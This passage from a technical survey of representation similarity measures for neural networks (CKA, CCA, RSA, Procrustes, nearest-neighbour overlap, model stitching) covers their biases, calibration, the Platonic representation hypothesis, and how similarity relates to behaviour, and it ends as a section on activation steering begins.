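Researchers disagree about how much an index should ignore. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, Raghu and colleagues wanted invariance to every invertible linear map, because the next linear layer could undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues replied that no index with this invariance can give meaningful scores when there are more features than inputs. For example, three inputs with two features each form a triangle in the plane. A linear map plus a shift can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA gives every pair of triangles a perfect score. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 features, it gives a perfect score to almost any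 two tables of activations.

The name "CKA" also covers several indices. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compared versions with different kernels, estimators and scoring methods, and these versions gave different values on the same synthetic data. One version reports the angle whose cosine is CKA. Unlike 1 − CKA, this angle satisfies the triangle inequality, so it is the better choice as a distance measure.

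### A near-perfect score without the decision

Suppose a layer's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions with variances 100 and 1, and the model's decision depends only on the second. Let Y be a copy of X without the second direction. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2} \times 100} = 0.99995$$

although no later layer could recover the decision from Y. Deleting the first direction instead would leave the decision intact and give a CKA of 0.01. Linear CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so here the first direction counts 10,000 times as much as the second.

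The other indices are somewhat better or no better at detecting the loss. The Procrustes distance is a tenth of Y's overall size, which is small but noticeable. RSA stays close to 1, because the order of the distances changes only among pairs with similar first coordinates. If noise replaces the second direction, the two CCA correlations are 1 and 0, so their average falls to 0.5. But because none of these indices depends on what the later layers read, the average is also 0.5 if noise replaces the first direction, which the decision doesn't use.

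In some language models, one or two directions dominate the variance of a layer's activations, so linear CKA between two such layers mostly compares those directions.

### Outliers and shifted groups

A few unusual inputs can also dominate the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed a copy of X in which a fraction ρ of the rows stay where they are and all the others move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

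$$\frac{\rho}{1 - \rho} \cdot \frac{\|m\|^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

where m is the mean of the rows that stay and the λ_i are the variances of X along its principal components. A single outlier is the case ρ = 1/n, since moving every other row away from one point is the same as moving that point away from the rest.

In a table of 1,000 activations with variance 1 in each of 25 directions, a typical activation has length 5. Moving one activation in a copy of this table by a distance of 50 lowers the CKA between the two tables from 1 to about 0.83. Moving it by 500 lowers CKA to about 0.025, although the other 999 rows are still identical. An outlier present in *both* tables instead pulls CKA toward 1, however much the other rows differ. Davari and colleagues cite a real case in which a few dominant inputs produced the high similarity between the later layers of large image models.

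The theorem also covers shifts of whole classes. If two classes of equal size lie on either side of a flat boundary, one class can move any distance parallel to the boundary, and the same classifier still separates them with the same margin. In the 25-dimensional example, with each class mean half a unit from the centre, CKA falls toward 0.05 as the class moves farther. The next layer's weights may be perpendicular to the shift, in which case that layer does not respond to it.

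These limits apply to extreme shifts, and moderate shifts distort CKA less. But language models produce extreme activations at the first token of a text, so CKA is worth computing both with and without those tokens.

### More features than inputs

Two unrelated tables get a positive CKA score, because in a finite sample unrelated features still correlate a little by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show how these small correlations add up. For two independent tables with d uncorrelated features of variance 1, the expected squared size of the sample cross-covariance is d²/(n − 1). Dividing by the tables' own expected sizes gives a CKA of about

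$$\frac{d}{n + d}$$

With 4,096 features and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would score 0.8. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers this chance score. For Gaussian data, one can replace d with the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i². At 50 effective dimensions, the chance score is about 0.05.

CKA is also inflated when the tables are related. If the true CKA is 0.25, the same 4,096 features and 1,024 inputs give a score of about 0.85. Wider models can seem more alike simply because they are wider. For unrelated tables, the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, and RSA stayed near zero in the simulations of Gröger and colleagues.

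One remedy is a *debiased* estimator. Every row has a large inner product with itself, so XXᵀ and YYᵀ both have large diagonals and agree there even when the models have nothing in common. The debiased version sets both diagonals to zero. If K and L are the resulting matrices and **1** is a column of ones, it replaces each product in the formula for CKA with

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)} \left[ \text{tr}(KL) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2} \, \mathbf{1}^\top K L \, \mathbf{1} \right]$$

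This estimates each product without bias, although the ratio that makes up CKA can still have a small bias and can be slightly negative.

The alternative from Gröger and colleagues works for any index with a known maximum. They shuffle the rows of Y, which breaks the pairing between the tables but leaves each table's own structure intact, and recompute the score. After at least 200 shuffles, they take the 95th percentile τ of the scores, including the observed one, and report

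$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}, \; 0\right)$$

In the example above, s is 0.85 and τ is close to 0.8, so the calibrated score is about 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, which is the true value. On simulated data, the calibrated scores also closely matched an existing debiased CKA. Shuffling assumes the inputs are interchangeable, so if many rows come from the same document, the shuffle has to keep those rows together.

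### The best of many layer pairs

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer one gives 768 chances to find a high score by luck. For unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum by

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$$

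where M is the number of pairs, μ is the average chance score, σ describes the spread of chance scores and C is a constant. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M, but it still grows with depth.

Calibrating each pair separately doesn't solve this. At a 5% threshold, about 38 of the 768 pairs would pass by chance on average. Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrate the maximum itself. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recompute the scores for all pairs, record the highest and repeat. In simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, the raw maximum and the maximum of separately calibrated scores both rose with depth, while the calibrated maximum stayed flat.

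### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks may represent a pair of photographs as similar because the photographs are similar, regardless of what the networks have learned. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two random image networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. The CKA between the random networks' first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version fine-tuned on other images, although the trained pair should have far more in common.

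The correction computes a matrix K₀ of similarities between the raw inputs and subtracts the best-fitting multiple of it from each network's similarity matrix before comparing the networks. With this correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the trained ones 0.72, which is the expected order. But the comparison used only 20 images, so chance correlation among the many features may explain part of the original 0.99.

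A larger test on CIFAR-10 images is more convincing. Cui and colleagues checked how often the similarity between two networks trained on different image datasets exceeded the range for pairs of random networks. Averaged over the network's blocks, the correction raised this share from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, corrected CKA exceeded the random range for every trained pair, while ordinary CKA did so for none. In the last four blocks, no index exceeded it for any pair, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes.

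The correction assumes that input similarity contributes linearly to each network's similarities. It also treats anything a network preserves from its input as uninteresting, though the network may have learned what to preserve. For text, the correction requires a measure of similarity between inputs, and there is no obvious way to compute one from raw tokens.

Shuffling doesn't replace this correction, because it breaks the link between the inputs as well as the link between the models. Gröger and colleagues found calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks that processed the same Gaussian inputs. But high-dimensional Gaussian inputs are all about equally dissimilar, so they probably contribute little to the measured similarity between networks, much less than photographs would.

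### Noise in the observations

Studies that compare image models with language models usually pair each image with one caption. Another person would have mentioned other details, and a language model's activation reflects those choices. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, Kutlu (2026) treats them as measurement noise. Let B be the covariance of a model's average activations for each scene, and W the covariance of the deviations due to particular captions. For the mean of r captions, the observed CKA is the CKA between the scene averages multiplied by a reliability factor for each model:

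$$\text{CKA}_{\text{obs}} = \text{CKA}^* \cdot A_x \cdot A_y, \qquad A(r) = \frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B + W/r\|_F}$$

If captions vary exactly as much as scenes in every direction, the reliability A is 0.5 for one caption and 0.83 for the mean of five. If the caption noise lies in directions where the scenes don't vary, averaging five captions raises A from 0.5 to 0.94. The classical Spearman–Brown correction assumes the first case, so it understates the benefit of averaging in every other case.

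Kutlu compared the image model DINOv2-g with 16 language models on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips. For the videos, Kutlu used two captions per clip to predict the CKA measured with the mean of 6, 12 or 18 captions. The predictions were within 0.004 of the measured values on average. The equivalent errors for photographs were 0.009 to 0.014, but they were too uncertain to pass the threshold set in advance.

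The correction changed the ranking of models:

| | Raw CKA, video | Text reliability | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 (22 million parameters) | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |

MiniLM is a sentence encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, so its activations depend less on a caption's wording. On both datasets, raw CKA fell as the Pythia models grew, mostly because text reliability fell. The corrected CKA rose slightly for photographs and stayed nearly flat for videos.

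A shared caption can also inflate similarity when both models are language models. On the photographs, the median CKA between two language models was 0.574 when both read the same caption and 0.193 when they read different captions of the same image. The higher figure includes the effect of shared wording, which belongs in a comparison of how the models represent a particular sentence but not in a comparison of how they represent the scene.

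The correction breaks down when reliability is very low. At one early layer of the smallest Pythia model, it raised a raw CKA of 0.004 to 0.919, a value Kutlu advises against interpreting. The corrected value also describes agreement about the average human caption, which may leave out much of the scene.

Noise during *training* lowers similarity too, and no correction at measurement time can remove it, because the networks really have learned different things. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on independently noisy samples of the same task. For a two-layer linear network with α training examples per input dimension, they derive a correlation between the learned representations of

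$$\rho^* = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + 1/(\alpha - 1)} \quad \text{for } \alpha > 1$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. With SNR = 1, the correlation is 0.5 at α = 2 but only 0.09 at α = 1.1. It is zero at α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit its data exactly, and with still fewer examples it is positive again. The derivation makes strong simplifying assumptions, but nonlinear networks trained on real data showed the same dip. Two models can therefore become less alike as their training data grow, even though the task stays the same. Umar and Laio measured this with a score based on neighbour ranks, because CKA mainly captures linear correspondence.

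### Do models converge on shared representations?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Their main evidence was that stronger language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, measured on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. But stronger models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both inflate some indices.

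Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibrated scores, for up to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They measured how strongly each index correlated with the language model's capability:

| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
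| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend largely disappears for the global indices, which depend on all pairs of inputs, but remains for the local ones, which depend only on near neighbours. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis.

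All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance under both global and local indices, so the result concerns only whether similarity grows. The evidence against global growth is also less uniform than the conclusion suggests, since linear CKA still had a correlation of 0.45, which is weaker than before but not negligible. Debiased CKA had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration even though it corrects for width, so the search over layers may account for much of its trend.

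The local result depends on how "local" is defined. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, which may include quite different images if the collection contains nothing closer. They kept the same queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections. The overlap between DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model for k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million, but it remained stable when k grew to stay at 1% of the collection. Likewise, the trend with capability vanished among a million inputs for k = 10 and returned for the nearest 1%.

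A small difference between representations can cause such a fall. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, deleting the second direction leaves roughly 40% of each point's ten nearest neighbours unchanged if there are 1,000 Gaussian activations, but only about 1% if there are a million. If we instead count the nearest 1% of the million as neighbours, the overlap is again roughly 40%. The two tables differ in only 1% of their variance in every case, so a tiny overlap at a fine scale doesn't mean that two models' representations are mostly different.

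As a control, Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of vision models and pairs of language models on the same large collections. Their overlaps stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so fine-scale agreement is possible. But both models in each pair received the same images or captions, which can raise similarity a great deal, as Kutlu found for CKA. Caption noise also lowers the overlap between images and text. Averaging five captions per photograph raised the overlap between DINOv2-g and Pythia-6.9B from 0.118 to 0.211.

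Longer captions should help for a similar reason. On ImageNet photographs with detailed machine-written captions, the similarity between vision and language models rose with caption length until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. This similarity was 83% to 92% of the similarity between vision models under CKA, but only 51% to 58% under RSA. Three directions of variation accounted for most of the CKA score, and including more directions lowered the RSA score from 0.75 to 0.55. So the two kinds of model agree on a few broad distinctions and order the rest differently. Koepke and colleagues describe the gap as largest for fine structure, but their results within a single class of objects don't fit this description well. There, the RSA similarity between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of that between vision models, a smaller gap than for the whole collection.

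The local trend may also be ending. When Koepke and colleagues applied the original 1,024-input test to newer language models, similarity to DINOv2 levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rose. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than their own average did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction. All these tests held the vision model fixed, so they don't show whether similarity would keep rising if both kinds of model improved together.

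## Whether similar representations mean similar behaviour

Even a similarity index free of sampling error and bias may not reflect how similarly two models behave. Models can have similar representations but different outputs, or different representations but similar outputs, so an inference in either direction needs its own evidence.

We can measure how often two models agree on a given set of inputs by running both and comparing their outputs. A similarity index adds information only if it predicts differences on inputs we haven't tried or shows where in the network a difference arises.

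### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a similarity index should be *sensitive* to changes that affect what a network can do and *specific*, meaning unaffected by changes that don't. They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a version of CCA that weights each correlation by how much of the representation it accounts for. Most of their experiments used BERT, an early language model.

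To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a sentiment probe on what remained. The probe was 80% accurate on the full representation, and guessing would give 50%. They counted a change as detectable once an index measured it as larger than the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
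|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA was the most sensitive metric but failed the specificity test. By its measure, layer 7 of one model was closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a model with a different seed.

They then turned the two criteria into a score. From a set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. For each of the others, they computed its distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy, and the score is the rank correlation between the two:

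| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe accuracy, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe accuracy, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Model accuracy, misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model accuracy, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
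| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model accuracy, numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the best index or close to it in the first four rows, and Ding and colleagues recommended it for this consistency.

The high correlations in the first two rows are weak evidence about behaviour, because a probe is a new classifier and its accuracy shows what information a representation contains, not what the model does with it. These tests are also fairly easy to score well on. Deleting more components tends to lower accuracy and raise every index, and a rank correlation depends only on order, so an index can score well even if it hardly changes until the end of the deletions. CKA, for example, scored 0.75 on deletion although it missed most of the damage.

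The last three rows use the model's own accuracy on unusual test questions, while the indices use activations on ordinary text. The third row is therefore evidence that an index can predict differences on inputs it was not computed from. But the correlations are close to zero in the last two rows, and for numerical reasoning they were not statistically significant at most layers. Correlations were also weak on corrupted images, averaging 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. One explanation Ding and colleagues offer is that accuracy varied less between models in these tests than in the third row, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

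A difference in accuracy is also a crude measure of behavioural difference, because two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly can disagree on up to 40% of them.

### Later benchmarks

The good result for Procrustes distance has not always replicated. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) repeated the probe-based tests on image classifiers. When layers and seeds varied, the rank correlation for Procrustes distance was 0.99 for one combination of architecture and dataset but not significant for another. The correlation for CKA stayed between 0.86 and 0.99.

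Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 indices on language, image and graph networks. Two of their six tests measure behaviour directly. They trained ten models that differed only in their seeds and compared all 45 pairs at the last hidden layer. They then correlated each index with the models' difference in accuracy and with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. For BERT models that classify film reviews, the results included:

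| Index | Correlation with accuracy difference | Correlation with divergence |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| Procrustes distance | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 |

A positive correlation means that the index tends to rate pairs as less similar when their predictions differ more. Most of these indices carry some information about how much the predictions differ, but even a correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. PWCCA tended to rate pairs with more different predictions as more similar. The 45 pairs are drawn from the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than 45 independent comparisons would.

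No index was consistently best. Averaged over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. One test checked whether an index could separate models trained to rely on different *shortcuts*, artificial features that reveal the correct label. On one set of image models, most indices scored at or near the maximum of 1. On BERT, the best score was 0.64, and CKA scored 0.38. So two language models that rely on different cues, and would presumably fail on different inputs, may still get a high similarity score.

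The language part of ReSi covers BERT, its variant ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, all fine-tuned as classifiers, so it provides no direct evidence about models that generate free text.

Later work on larger language models suggests that similar representations and similar behaviour are linked. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) found that when a Qwen3 model answered multiple-choice questions more consistently across a pair of languages, its activations for translated sentences in those languages also tended to be more similar. This correlation covers a few layers, and the amount of training text could explain it, because a model trained on little text in a language may both represent that language differently and answer worse in it.

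*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models on web text. The average RSA score was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but about 0.10 among close neighbours. Part of this drop comes from the method, which selects pairs of sentences that are close in at least one of the two models. That selection alone would make two unrelated sets of distances negatively correlated.

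Their other experiment is more relevant to behaviour. They gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions, and measured how much the RSA score fell. It fell much more when they changed the scope of a logical word, such as what a "not" applies to, than when they changed who did what to whom. But changing "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog" reverses the correct answer to many questions. An index that changes little after such a swap will probably also fail to detect a model that confuses the two roles.

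### Similar representations, different predictions

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied image classifiers trained to resist *adversarial* changes, which are small alterations to an image that cause a wrong prediction. Earlier work had suggested that such training makes models nearly interchangeable. On the ImageNet dataset, the models' representations became more similar as robustness increased, according to all four measures used, but their predictions agreed less often.

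They then took the most robust models and separated the images on which two models agreed from those on which they disagreed. CKA, Procrustes similarity and a measure based on topology all showed more similar representations for the images on which the models disagreed. Nearest-neighbour overlap was slightly lower for those images, by less than one neighbour out of ten. CKA tends to be higher for smaller samples, which could explain part of its result if the models disagreed on fewer images than they agreed on. None of the four measures showed the large drop in similarity that one might expect when models disagree.

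Two models can represent inputs identically and still classify them differently. Suppose that, for any given image, two networks compute the same activation, a single number. One classifies the image as "wolf" if the activation is above 0, and the other if it is above 0.2. They disagree on every image whose activation is between 0 and 0.2, but no similarity index at this layer can detect the difference, because their representations are the same.

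To test this explanation, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich replaced each model's final classifier with a newly trained one. The new classifiers were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement, but they agreed with each other more often than the originals did, except in some pairs involving one small network. This supports the idea that much of the disagreement arose in the final layer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they trained all the new classifiers with the same recipe on ordinary images, and a shared recipe could itself increase agreement.

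The rise in similarity was also specific to one dataset. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only nearest-neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness.

### What identical predictions guarantee

Two models that give the same probability to every token on every input can still have different final activations, because the unembedding vectors can offset any invertible linear change to them. If the models have the same width and satisfy a condition called *diversity*, their final activations λ and λ′ can differ only by such a change, so λ = Aλ′ for a single invertible matrix A. Diversity means that the differences between final activations span the whole space, and so do the differences between unembedding vectors.

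Two models with identical predictions can have low CKA, because a linear relationship between their representations preserves linear probes but not distances or angles. Suppose the first model's representation λ varies equally along 100 uncorrelated directions, and the second model's representation is Aλ, where A stretches one of those directions tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged. The CKA between the two models is then 0.20, while CCA gives a perfect score.

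*All or None* extends the theorem to models of different widths and to models that lack diversity. Some components of λ may then have no effect on any logit, and two models with identical predictions can differ in those components in any way, including non-linearly. The remaining components are still linearly related.

The paper uses this to work out which linear properties such models must share. One is *relational linearity*. For a text s followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", this property holds if the components of λ after the question that determine whether the model answers "yes" or "no" are a linear function, plus a constant, of λ at the end of s. A linear probe at the end of s can then recover the answer the model would give. If the property involves only components that affect the logits, either all models with the same predictions have it or none do.

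Parallel vectors have a weaker guarantee. If the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model, the two must be parallel in the other model only within the components that matter for prediction. Researchers still often see such parallels in plots of the full vectors. *All or None* suggests that the choice of width, architecture or training algorithm may favour models with this extra regularity.

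### Almost identical predictions

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and the guarantee doesn't hold when their predictions differ even slightly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models' predictions, averaged over inputs, can be arbitrarily small while their final activations are far from linearly related.

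A version of their construction with four labels shows why. Let each image's final activation be a point on a circle of radius 1, determined by its label:

| | Truck | Ship | Horse | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Model 2 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

Each label's unembedding vector points in the same direction as the representations of its images but has length ρ. The models are identical except that ship and horse have swapped places. No linear map can take one arrangement to the other, because truck and horse are opposite in model 1 but perpendicular in model 2.

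With ρ = 3, both models assign the correct label a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. With ρ = 10, both assign it 99.99%, and the divergence is 0.00045. Changing ρ doesn't change the activations, so CKA and the average canonical correlation are 0.5 in both cases. The models still differ in which wrong label is most likely, but as ρ grows, the probability of any wrong label becomes negligible.

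Linear probes don't necessarily transfer between models either. Trucks and ships carry freight, while horses and automobiles mostly carry people. A probe with weights (1, 1) separates the two groups in model 1. In model 2, trucks and ships lie at opposite ends of one axis, and horses and automobiles lie at opposite ends of the other, so no linear probe can separate the two groups.

The two models also respond differently to interventions. Halfway between truck and horse, model 1 gives each of the four labels 25%, while model 2 with ρ = 10 gives truck and horse 50% each. Agreement on natural inputs therefore doesn't show that an intervention will have the same effect in both.

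Nielsen and colleagues found a similar swap in image classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions in the final layer. In one classifier, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The two had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and their representations had an average canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the pair shows that models can perform equally well with dissimilar representations, but not that models with nearly equal predictions can have dissimilar representations. Two dimensions also force the ten clusters into a ring, whereas a wider layer would let all the classes be equally far apart.

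### A distance that does give a guarantee

KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so it is nearly blind to differences among unlikely labels. In the example with ρ = 10, the log-probability of "ship" for a picture of a truck is about −10 in model 1 and −20 in model 2. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance based on log-probabilities, in which unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. For a label y, its main term is

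$$\sqrt{\text{Var}_x\left[\frac{\ln p(y \mid x)}{\psi_y} - \frac{\ln p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'_y}\right]}$$

where the variance is over inputs x, and $\psi_y$ is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the log-odds of y against a fixed reference label. The *log-likelihood variance distance* is the largest of these terms over the labels and of similar terms with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. It also includes two terms that compare the scales ψ, which are needed to make it a true distance.

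They prove that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. In simulations of their construction, KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the unembedding vectors grew, but the new distance stayed at about 1.32 and the representations stayed almost entirely dissimilar.

The guarantee is less surprising than it may sound, because the theorem multiplies the final activations by differences between unembedding vectors before comparing them, which turns them into log-odds. So the guarantee is roughly that models with similar log-probabilities have similar log-odds, which determine the final activations up to a linear map.

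The assumptions are also demanding. Both models must have the same number of dimensions, d. Excluding one reference label, any d labels must have linearly independent unembedding vectors, measured relative to the reference label. Three unused tokens with identical vectors would violate this. Because the dissimilarity measure can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), or about 0.0001 for 4,096 dimensions. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply.

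Training may still produce more similarity than the theorems guarantee. When Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks of 16 to 256 units per layer on an artificial task, the wider networks were closer to one another under the new distance and had more similar representations. All of these results concern the final layer. No comparable theorem covers intermediate layers, where even models with identical predictions are not known to have linearly related representations.

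### Stitching two networks together

*Model stitching* tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. An input goes through the early layers of a source network, a fitted map T converts the resulting activation, and the later layers of a receiving network complete the computation. Both networks stay frozen, and the score is usually the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's own. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) argues that stitching can lead to different conclusions than similarity indices do, and that T's capacity should be low enough that it can't improve the network on its own. Most studies use a linear map plus a constant for T.

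There are two common ways to fit T. *Direct matching* minimises the average squared difference between the converted activations and the receiver's own activations for the same inputs. *Task loss matching* trains T to make the stitched network perform well. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that training towards the correct labels and training towards the receiver's predictions gave highly correlated results.

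The map with the smallest squared error may not give the stitched network the highest accuracy. Suppose the receiver has a coordinate that is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, and the receiver answers "dog" when this coordinate exceeds 0.8 and "cat" otherwise. Dogs and cats are equally common, and the source network has only a yes-or-no signal for "dog" that is right 75% of the time. The least-squares map converts "yes" to 0.75 and "no" to 0.25. Both values are below 0.8, so the stitched network always answers "cat" and is right 50% of the time. A map that converts "yes" to 1 and "no" to 0 makes it right 75% of the time, although the average squared error rises from 0.19 to 0.25.

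Measuring the error with a different fixed metric wouldn't fix this, because the best-fitting T doesn't depend on the metric, just as the best eraser doesn't in concept erasure. The choice of metric matters only if T is restricted, for example to rotations.

### When stitching misleads

Training T on the task avoids this problem but creates another. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether each method could match a layer to itself within one network, and to the corresponding layer in a network with a different seed. They used image classifiers: ResNet-18, with eight candidate layers, and a small vision transformer, with twelve.

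| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seed, ResNet | Different seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by squared error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
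| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Some of these failures may be near-ties, since many distant layers could be stitched with excellent accuracy. But a score that barely distinguishes distant layers is a poor measure of similarity. *Model Stitching* (2023) had already reported high accuracy when stitching distant layers, mainly from a later layer back to an earlier one.

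Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish the receiver's natural activations from the converted ones. After task loss matching, the detectors could often separate the two completely, even though the stitched networks performed well. The map had produced unnatural activations that happened to trigger the right answers. Direct matching mostly gave high accuracy only when the converted activations looked natural. Its rank correlation with differences in probe accuracy was also 0.86 to 0.98 across all their tests. They conclude that task loss matching is still useful for showing that two representations are incompatible when it fails, although its success doesn't show that they are compatible.

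Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give more extreme examples in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They successfully stitched into image classifiers networks trained on unrelated tasks and other kinds of data, and even random noise arranged in clusters. This works because a classifier's later layers need only one recognisable activation per label. If the noise has one cluster for each label, a map can send each cluster to an activation that produces that label.

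*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that training the stitching map T with the usual cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising the information about the labels that the receiver's representation has and the source's lacks, counting only information that maps of the chosen kind can use. A good stitching score therefore means that the source contains enough accessible information about the labels, but not that the two networks obtained it from the same features. The score also depends on direction, since a detailed representation can often replace a simple one but not the reverse.

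Suppose one network recognises tomatoes by colour and another by shape. If every tomato in the test data is red and round, the networks stitch together perfectly, but they will disagree about a green tomato. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that such errors occur because standard stitching ignores the networks' *invariances*, the changes to an input that leave a representation the same. Here, the colour network is invariant to shape and the shape network to colour. Testing the stitched network on green tomatoes and red boxes would expose the difference, as would comparing the original networks' answers on the same pictures.

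## What the choice of metric changes in activation steering

Steering a model requires choosing a direction and how far to move along it. A metric can inform both choices, but its benefits are easy to confuse with those of a stronger or weaker push, because steering strength is set in different units for each method.

### Equal lengths, unequal doses

Let s be a steering vector scaled to length 1, and let h be an activation of length r whose cosine with s is c. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, work out how large a multiple of s one must add to bring that cosine to a target γ:

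$$\alpha = r\left(\gamma \, \sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}} \; - \; c\right)$$

A step of 5.8 along s raises the cosine with s from 0 to 0.5 for a perpendicular activation of length 10. The same step raises it only to 0.28 for a perpendicular activation of length 20. If an activation of length 10 starts with a cosine of 0.3, the step raises it to 0.68.

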